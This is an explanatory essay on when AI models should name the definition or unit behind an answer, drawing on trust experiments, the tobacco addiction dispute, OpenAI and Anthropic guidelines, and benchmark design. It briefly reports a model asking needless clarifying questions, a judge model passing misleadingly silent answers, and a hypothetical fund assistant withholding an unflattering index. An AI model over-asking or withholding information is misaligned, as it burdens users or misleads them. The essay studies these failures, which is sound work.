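The sentence "American unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in a year" depends on a definition of unemployment, a method of seasonal adjustment and a rule for using new population estimates. Explaining all three would make the answer several times as long, and most readers want only the two percentages.

Caveats may also make the rest of an answer worse. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), researchers told models to avoid definite claims and use words such as "may" and "might". The instruction did not limit the length or depth of the answers, but performance fell by about 26% for both a Llama and a Qwen model. Flagging a convention doesn't require this kind of hedging, because a model can name a definition and then make a definite claim. Still, developers who want more flags should check that their instructions don't produce vague answers instead.

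Readers who see too many flags may stop noticing them. *Safety Nudges* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less and less attention to repeated security warnings. Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about possible drug allergies. According to the review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, doctors at two large medical centres overrode 83.3% of these warnings in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013.

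According to the review, override rates are high because the warnings are not specific enough, so the doctors may often have been right to ignore them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguished two possible causes of alert fatigue. Doctors may have too much work to separate useful alerts from useless ones, or they may become desensitised by seeing the same alert repeatedly. If chatbot users react either way, a standard disclaimer at the end of every answer would be a particularly poor kind of flag.

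General expressions of doubt give readers little guidance. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so a reader who relied on hedges to find errors would have missed about three quarters of them. A model told to flag every ambiguity it detects would add many useless flags, because models often call clear questions ambiguous.

These findings are a good reason not to flag everything, but they are weaker evidence against an occasional flag of a few words, which doesn't interrupt the reader the way a warning box does.

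Asking the user which convention they mean would avoid a caveat, but clarifying questions can make people less careful about errors. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. For half of the people, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one good recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. The people who had answered questions felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered, even though the error concerned something the question hadn't asked about. Someone who has just told a chatbot which definition of unemployment to use might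 also check the figure less carefully.

### How caveats affect trust

A flag could also make readers doubt a fact that is not in doubt. The best evidence on how people react to caveats comes from van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. One group read only the estimate. A second group also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". These are the average ratings across the three topics:

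| Caveat | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Numerical range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Vague statement in words | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Readers noticed both caveats, but only the vague one clearly reduced their trust. Across four experiments, the vague statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and the range lowered it by 0.15. The researchers also tested a range with 1,531 readers of an article on the BBC News website. The range made the unemployment rate seem less certain but had no significant effect on trust.

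In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern, with smaller effects, among 10,519 people in 12 countries. A vague caveat about a COVID-19 statistic reduced trust in the number by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale, and a range reduced it by 0.15.

Less trust is not always bad. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a confident tone raised people's trust even in wrong answers. Readers who learn that a figure is an estimate also have good reason to trust it less. But a flag about a definition gives the reader no new reason to doubt the survey, so if it lowered trust in the survey, that would be a real drawback.

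All these caveats concerned evidence, so the experiments do not directly measure the harm done by caveats about convention. But a flag such as "on the official measure, which leaves out people who have stopped looking" is specific, as the ranges were, and does not suggest that the number might be wrong. It would probably do less harm than a vague statement that unemployment can be defined in different ways.

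Readers may miss a very short caveat. When van der Bles and colleagues added only the words "an estimated" before a figure, readers considered it no less certain than a figure with no caveat. A single word such as "officially" might be just as easy to miss.

### Is nicotine addictive?

Some people raise doubts about definitions deliberately, to avoid a question of fact. In 1994 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, told an advisory committee on drug abuse that scientists had no agreed definition of addiction. It argued that calling a substance addictive was therefore more a matter of opinion than of verifiable fact. Elias, Hendlin and Ling (2018) describe this episode in *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* and write that the tobacco industry had believed since the 1960s that nicotine was addictive.

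By 1997 the company had conceded that smoking was addictive "under some definitions". The Associated Press' *Tobacco head says ideas of addiction have changed* reports that the company's chief executive, Geoffrey Bible, read this statement aloud at a trial in Minnesota. He added that people used the word in different ways and that its definition had changed a great deal over several decades.

Mars and Ling (2008) trace the two definitions of addiction that expert witnesses used in lawsuits against tobacco companies. In 1957 the World Health Organization defined addiction as involving intoxication, increasing doses, physical dependence and harm to society as well as to the user. An advisory committee to the US Surgeon General adopted this definition in 1964 and classified smoking as a "habituation" rather than an addiction. Maurice Seevers, the member who persuaded the committee to use this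 definition, had been a consultant to the American Tobacco Company. Also in 1964, the World Health Organization revised its criteria and no longer required intoxication. In 1988 the Surgeon General, relying partly on the revised criteria, called nicotine addictive.

The basic test separates what depends on these definitions from what does not:

| Question | 1957 definition | 1988 definition |
|---|---|---|
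| Is smoking addictive? | No, because it does not intoxicate | Yes |
| Do many smokers find it hard to stop? | Yes | Yes |
| Does nicotine act on the brain? | Yes | Yes |

Only the first answer changes. Philip Morris correctly identified a convention, but used it to suggest that the facts about smoking were a matter of opinion too. A jury deciding whether a smoker was free to stop needs the answer to the second question, which researchers can study without using the word "addiction". For example, Hilts (1994) reported in *Is Nicotine Addictive?* that about 45% of heavily dependent cocaine users rated their urge to smoke at least as strong as their urge to take cocaine.

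Even the people who preferred the old definition accepted that stopping could be hard. The 1964 committee wrote that its label "carries with it no implication that the habit may be broken easily". Richard Carchman, a toxicologist at Philip Morris, testified that some smokers had a hard time quitting. The company later accepted publicly that smoking was addictive. When a lawyer asked him whether anything had changed scientifically between 1994 and 2000, he answered, "Nothing." The company had no new evidence, so its answer changed because it chose a different definition.

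The lawsuits also show how deference can fail. Witnesses on both sides cited the Surgeon General as their authority, but many of the companies' witnesses used the 1964 definition and their opponents used the one from 1988. Putnam's argument still applies, because the older definition was out of date and anyone who deferred to current experts would have used the newer one. Deference is harder to defend when two definitions are current at the same time, as with definitions of species.

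A model that answers "it depends on how you define addiction" makes the same mistake as Philip Morris, even if it has no motive to mislead. A plain "yes" is much better. "Yes, by current medical definitions, and many smokers find it very hard to stop" is also good, because it casts no doubt on the facts. Philip Morris's phrase "under some definitions" also showed that the answer depended on a definition, but the company didn't say which definitions it meant or what was true of smokers under all of them.

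## When a model should state the convention, and how to test it

Stating the convention helps readers who use a different one but slightly delays everyone else. Developers therefore need a rule for when a model should state it, and a test of whether the model follows that rule.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, includes such a rule (OpenAI, 2025). A model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking the user. It should first try to find the missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web. Stating an assumption that the user can correct may be better than asking a trivial question.

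OpenAI gives two examples of ambiguous requests. If someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant a different Rochester. OpenAI counts asking "New York or Minnesota?" first as a mistake. But if someone asks for the roster of "the giants", the model should ask whether they mean the San Francisco baseball team, the New York football team or the Japanese baseball team. It may give the San Francisco roster without asking only if it has a reason to, such as knowing the user supports that team.

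The answer that OpenAI rejects in the second example begins by naming the San Francisco Giants, so readers can tell which team it assumes. A fan of the New York team would see at once that it was the wrong list, but would still have to ask again. Likewise, a flag warns a student in Minnesota that the answer is about the wrong Rochester, but doesn't give them the information they wanted. OpenAI doesn't explain why the two cases differ. Presumably most people who ask about Rochester mean the larger city, in New York, whereas "the Giants" doesn't obviously mean one team.

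Under OpenAI's stricter rule about lying, a model should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. A fund company's assistant would break this rule if it left out the name of an index because a different index would make the fund look worse, but not if it had never considered the second index. Only an explicit instruction can override this rule, whereas context alone can override the guideline about assumptions. A company could give its assistant such an instruction, though OpenAI warns that misleading people may violate its usage policies.

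OpenAI also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking works less well when a question has two accepted conventions, because the same answer can be right under one and wrong under the other. Naming the convention solves the problem. "Pluto is not a planet under the 2006 definition" is confident and right, because the last four words specify the convention rather than hedge the answer.

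Another example in the Model Spec shows how easily people can mistake why two figures differ. It says that a model asked for the population of Paraguay should give an estimate of 6,972,807 for January 2025, based on United Nations data, and not the 6,109,644 people counted in the 2022 census. OpenAI says the census is probably out of date. But the estimate is 14% higher, so the population would have had to grow by more than 6% a year, and Paraguay's grows by little more than 1%. Most of the gap must therefore come from an empirical disagreement about how many people live there, and a better answer would give both figures.

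According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the Model Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "When did astronomers discover that Pluto isn't a planet?" has such a premise, because astronomers decided this rather than discovered it.

A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their instructions. The new version keeps the idea of stating assumptions. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should state its assumption or ask, instead of deciding silently, when something is unclear or sensitive, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should cover every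 reading of an ambiguous question if it can. He finds the new version similar to the old one in practice, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases.

The revision also still has models approach questions objectively by default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can ask for a particular perspective, but a model should not infer one from what it thinks they want to hear. This suggests a limit on guessing conventions. A model can reasonably infer from a user's location that she measures fuel in imperial gallons, but it should not choose the broadest unemployment rate because she seems to want the economy to look bad.

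OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. In its own tests, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. That score covers the whole Spec, so it doesn't measure how often the models state an assumption.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says that Claude should be calibrated, expressing as much confidence as the evidence supports and no more. On contested political topics, Claude should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. This rules out calling the broadest American unemployment measure the "real" unemployment rate, which implies that the official rate is fake. Anthropic also warns that even-handedness does not justify false balance, so Claude should speak plainly when the evidence is clear, as it is on whether smoking is addictive.

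Under the constitution, Claude is not being dishonest when it answers within a framework that is clear from the context. If a pupil pastes in a worksheet that gives the 2006 definition of a planet and asks whether Pluto qualifies, "no" is a complete answer. Someone who asks without giving any context may not know that the answer depends on that definition, so the constitution supports stating it.

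### Four steps for choosing a response

Yadav and colleagues give a more specific order of preference for questions about investments:

1. If the assistant knows the relevant facts about the investor, it should answer for that investor.
2. If it doesn't, it should state the basis of its answer and name any alternatives that would change the answer materially.
3. It should ask only if it has no basis for an answer.
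4. It should decline if the data cannot answer the question.

For example, an assistant that doesn't know which plan of a fund the investor holds should give the returns of both plans, with labels.

The first step can fail because a model may not look up the facts available to it. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed to know either whether the investor lived abroad or what gains they had already made that tax year. It looked up the fact in 1 of 10 runs when a tool's description only mentioned it, and in all 10 when a tool or a one-line checklist required it. Developers who want a model to use the reader's own convention should therefore probably make it a required input.

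A model can also apply a known preference too widely. According to KIberblick, the new Model Spec tells models not to treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says so. For example, a user who asks for the broadest unemployment rate for one essay does not necessarily want that measure in later answers.

### What silence, flags and questions cost

Whether a flag is worthwhile depends on how likely the reader is to use another convention and how much harm a mismatch would do. If p is the chance of a mismatch and L is the average loss when one happens, then a silent answer costs p × L on average. A flag costs every reader a little time, c, and a question costs them more, q. If readers always notice flags, a model should add one whenever

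c < p × L

American and British drivers, for example, both measure fuel economy in "mpg", but the imperial gallon is about 1.2 times as large as the American one. A car that does 40 miles to the American gallon therefore does about 48 to the imperial gallon. Suppose a British driver sees this car listed at "40 mpg" and compares it with another that does 45 miles to the imperial gallon. She will choose the second car, although the first is more economical. If she drives 10,000 miles a year, the second car will use 1,010 litres of fuel and the first would have used 946. The extra 64 litres will add about £90 a year to her fuel bill if fuel is £1.40 a litre.

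Most people who ask about a car's fuel economy are not about to buy a car. If one misled reader in a hundred makes such a mistake, L is 90 pence. Suppose also that readers value their time at £15 an hour. Reading "US gallons" takes two seconds, which then costs 0.8 pence, and answering a question takes 20 seconds, which costs 8.3 pence.

| Who is asking | Chance of a mismatch | Loss from a mismatch | Cost of silence | Cost of a flag | Cost of a question |
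|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in Ohio | 0.1% | 90 pence | 0.09 pence | 0.8 pence | 8.3 pence |
| Someone whose location is unknown | 5% | 90 pence | 4.5 pence | 0.8 pence | 8.3 pence |
| The same, but choosing between two cars | 5% | £90 | £4.50 | 0.8 pence | 8.3 pence |

The model should give the person in Ohio a plain answer and add a flag for the other two. If a mismatch would cost 90 pence, a flag is worthwhile when the chance of a mismatch is above about 1%.

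These numbers are invented, and the table assumes that a flag always works. Some readers will miss it, or notice it but not know how to convert the figure. If this happens to a quarter of the readers who need the flag, its cost in the last row becomes

0.8 + 0.05 × 0.25 × 9,000 ≈ 113 pence

A question would then cost much less. In the second row, the flag would still be the best choice, at only about 2 pence. In both cases it is better to give both figures: "40 mpg, or 48 in imperial gallons". This takes another second or two to read, but the reader has nothing to convert.

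The comparison mostly agrees with the order that Yadav and colleagues recommend. When the reader's convention is known, p is close to zero and silence is best. When it isn't, a flag is usually less of a burden than a question. But their order doesn't account for the size of the loss, and when a mistake would be very serious, it can be worth asking even if the model has a reasonable basis for an answer. KIberblick describes an example from the new Model Spec, in which an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the recipient's bank details have changed.

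Each extra flag also makes readers less likely to notice the others. If an answer about American unemployment has room for only one flag, it should name the choice with the largest p × L. For most readers that is the choice of definition, which can nearly double the rate.

### Sample answers

The number of planets is almost purely a matter of convention, so a model can answer the question in two short sentences:

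> "Eight. Pluto has not counted since astronomers adopted a new definition in 2006."

When a model states the convention, the reader learns that somebody made a decision and what would be different without it. A child with a homework question doesn't need to hear about the definition that gives the solar system about 110 planets, but a student writing about the debate does. Saying "Scientists are still unsure whether Pluto is a planet" would be worse than not mentioning the convention at all, because it suggests that scientists are waiting for more evidence.

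The number of giraffe species depends on both evidence and a definition, so the answer should separate the two:

> "There are four species, according to the IUCN's 2025 assessment. Their genes and skulls show four distinct groups. Under a stricter definition of 'species', based on whether animals can interbreed at all, they would count as one species."

The second sentence reports evidence and is true whichever definition of "species" the reader prefers. Chalmers's method of barring the disputed word is a good way to find such sentences, since it shows what people can agree on without using the word.

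The expansion rate of the universe is an empirical dispute, so a model should report the disagreement:

> "Measurements based on nearby stars and supernovae put the universe's expansion rate at about 73.5 kilometres per second per megaparsec, while calculations from radiation left over from the early universe give about 67.4. The gap is too large to be due to chance, so one of the methods may contain an error, or the standard model of the universe may be wrong."

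A model would be wrong to tell the reader that the rate depends on how one defines expansion, or to average the two results and answer "about 70". That figure differs from both results by more than four times the stated error, so neither group of researchers has measured it.

The choice of verb can help show that a statement rests on a convention. "Counts as" and "leaves out" suggest a rule that people chose, while "measured" and "estimated" suggest something they tried to find out. So "the official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking" flags the convention better than "the official rate is estimated to be 4.0%", which is true but only indicates uncertainty in the survey.

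### Judges that see only the data

A developer could have a second model check each answer against the data, but silent readings pass this check because their figures are real. Yadav and colleagues tested how much more information such a judge needs. They had GPT-6.1 Sol judge 162 answers from their first study, in which models had received one vaguely named figure. There were 44 mislabels, which gave the figure a false name, 52 silent readings, 61 acceptable answers, and five answers that mixed up dates.

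The researchers gave the judge different information in each test. Sometimes they included what the user had meant. Sometimes they also included the data, or the data with a dictionary defining what each field measured. For instance, an entry could define the field "growth" as the change in a fund category's total assets.

| Did the judge know what the user meant? | What else it saw | Mislabels it identified, of 44 | Mislabels and silent readings it passed, of 96 | Acceptable answers it rejected, of 61 |
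|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only the question | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Yes | Data | 17 | 43 | 15 |
| Yes | Data and dictionary | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| No | Data | 23 | 53 | 15 |
| No | Data and dictionary | 40 | 42 | 17 |

The dictionary helped the judge find nearly all the mislabels, whether or not the judge knew what the user had meant. But in the last row, which is closest to real use, the judge passed 42 of the 52 silent readings, and these were the only bad answers it passed.

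The judge was following its instructions. In that test, the researchers had asked it whether each response answered the question as asked, and a response that picks one interpretation of a vague question without saying so does answer it. To fault such a response, the judge would have needed either a rule that answers must state their interpretation or a correct answer for each interpretation. Yadav and colleagues recommend trying these but tested neither.

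The data alone may even have made the judge more lenient. Given the user's intended meaning, the judge passed 18 bad answers without the data and 43 with it, perhaps because it found the answers' figures in the data and treated the match as evidence that they were right. But the change was concentrated in a few questions, and it was not statistically significant across all the bad answers when the researchers grouped them by question.

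Even the best of these judges would be hard to use as an automatic filter, because with the dictionary it rejected more than a quarter of the acceptable answers.

### A prompt that asks too many questions

Yadav and colleagues also tried to prevent bad answers by telling gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, to write down what the question asked for and what each data field measured before it answered. On 53 questions with vaguely named data, wrong answers fell from 38 to 9, but plainly correct answers also fell, from 11 to 0. The model asked the user a question 33 times, up from 1.

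Many of these questions were justified, because the data often lacked the figure the user wanted. The researchers judged the model's behaviour appropriate in 29 cases, up from 12, but a model that always asked would have behaved appropriately in 41. The model also asked on 21 of another 53 questions, where the data contained clearly labelled alternatives and asking was unnecessary.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad an unnecessary question is compared with a wrong answer. The researchers calculated that the prompt was the best of three policies only if an unnecessary question was between half as bad as a wrong answer and about as bad. Below that range, always asking was better, and above it, leaving the model alone was better. In the fuel example, a question costs 8.3 pence and a mismatch costs 90 pence, a ratio of about 0.09, so always asking would be the best of the three.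 But none of the three policies was to state the basis of the answer, which is even less trouble than asking.

The researchers' other attempts had less effect. Rewriting the users' questions to name the field they needed only reduced the number of wrong answers from 131 to 130 of 558. Removing the models' instruction to use any data provided did not reduce mislabels.

### Finding out which convention people use

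When a question is worth asking the user, its wording can determine whether the answer reveals anything. In *Illusion of Alignment*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) study conversations that end in agreement even though the people have understood something differently. In their example, a manager tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging a program, and the engineer agrees. The manager means an old version of the software for the Lua language, but the engineer spends the week preparing to use PyTorch, its modern successor. Asking "Do you both agree?" would not have helped, because both would have said yes.

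The researchers compared two ways of finding such misunderstandings. In the first, a model read a conversation and listed possible disagreements. In the second, it wrote multiple-choice questions about what the participants thought they had agreed on, and each participant answered separately. If they chose different options, they disagreed, so no model had to decide whether two differently worded replies meant the same thing. For Torch, one question might be which programming language the engineer should expect to see.

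To know the correct results in advance, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to invent conversations with hidden disagreements, 300 of them for the test. At least one disagreement in each conversation concerned a term that the two participants used for different things. Another model played the participants when they answered the questions. These are the results for GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models tested:

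| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing suspected disagreements | 29.6% | 36.1% | 32.2% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 44.7% | 57.7% | 49.5% |

Precision is roughly the share of suggestions or questions that revealed a real hidden disagreement, and recall is the share of the planted disagreements that the model found. Multiple-choice questions raised F1 for all nine models, by 5.7 to 17.9 points. The method is still far from reliable, since GPT-5.4 missed about 40% of the disagreements and more than half of its questions didn't count as successes.

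These participants were simulated, and GPT-5.4 both wrote the conversations and helped score the results. But Liu and colleagues also tried the method in 18 real meetings with 43 people. A small model trained for the task found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed they had not voiced.

The same approach could help a chatbot find out which convention a user has in mind. Many people could not answer "Which definition of unemployment do you mean?" because they have never had to choose one. "Should I count people who want a job but have stopped looking?" is much easier to answer, and the answer shows which definition to use. A good question of this kind describes a case that the competing definitions treat differently. Developers could also use such cases to check which definition a model is using. For example, a model that answers "eight planets" but also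 calls Ceres a planet has probably not applied one definition consistently.

### Scoring against one answer per convention

Most benchmarks have one official answer for each question, so they can't distinguish an answer that follows another convention from a mistake. Yadav and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include a reference answer for every acceptable interpretation and score whether the model established which one applied. For the American unemployment rate in November 2026, two references might be 4.0% for the official measure and about 7.5% for the broadest one. The scorer would first find the reference that matches the figure in an answer, then check whether the answer names the same measure:

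| Answer | Matching reference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "4.0% on the official measure" | Official | Correct, with a flag |
| "4.0%" | Official | Silent reading |
| "7.5% on the official measure" | Broadest | Mislabel |
| "5.5%" | None | Wrong figure |
| "It depends how you define unemployment" | None | No answer |

A benchmark with only one official answer would give the first two answers the same score. It would also score "7.5% on the broadest measure", which is correct, the same as "5.5%", which isn't.

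A number alone doesn't always show which convention an answer follows. Schools in Mexico and Russia both teach that there are six continents, but they count different ones. Yadav and colleagues had a similar problem with one fund, whose two plans returned 13.97% and 14.72% a year. They accepted answers within 5% of the reference, which for the higher return allowed an error of 0.74 points, almost as large as the gap between the plans. They therefore identified the plan by the label in each answer, not by the number.

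A person or a model also has to read the answers and record what they contain. Yadav and colleagues used AI models for this in their second study and ordinary code for the scoring. For the first study, which relied more on an AI model's judgement, a person with financial training rescored 50 answers without seeing the original scores. The new scores closely matched the originals on which answers were wrong (kappa = 0.90).

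A test containing only questions with several possible conventions would reward a model for stating the convention in every answer. A good test should therefore also include clear questions, questions whose context settles the convention, and empirical disputes that a model might wrongly attribute to definitions. The same question could appear twice, once from a user in Ohio and once from a user whose location is unknown, and a good model would state the convention only in the second case.

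We can use the costs from the fuel example to turn the results into a single score. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and 20 of them involve an open convention that could matter to the reader. Suppose also that readers always notice flags. Each silent reading costs 4.5 pence and each flag 0.83 pence before rounding.

| Model | Flags on the 20 open questions | Flags on the other 80 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
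| Never adds flags | 0 | 0 | 90 pence |
| Always adds flags | 20 | 80 | 83 pence |
| Adds them selectively | 15 | 10 | 43 pence |

The selective model misses a quarter of the open questions and adds ten needless flags, but its total penalty is about half that of either of the others. If readers stopped noticing flags that appeared in every answer, the second model would do worse than the first. The result depends on the penalties the developer chooses, which are also a convention, so anyone who publishes such a score should publish the penalties with it.

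The hardest part of building this test is deciding which conventions get a reference answer. For unemployment and units, developers can take the reference answers from official publications. For bird species, they would have to decide whether a definition used by some museum researchers is accepted widely enough to include, and for a word like "toxic" there is no official list. A first test could therefore use units, official statistics and planets, where the references are easy to defend, and add giraffes and birds to see whether models can separate evidence from definition when both affect the answer.
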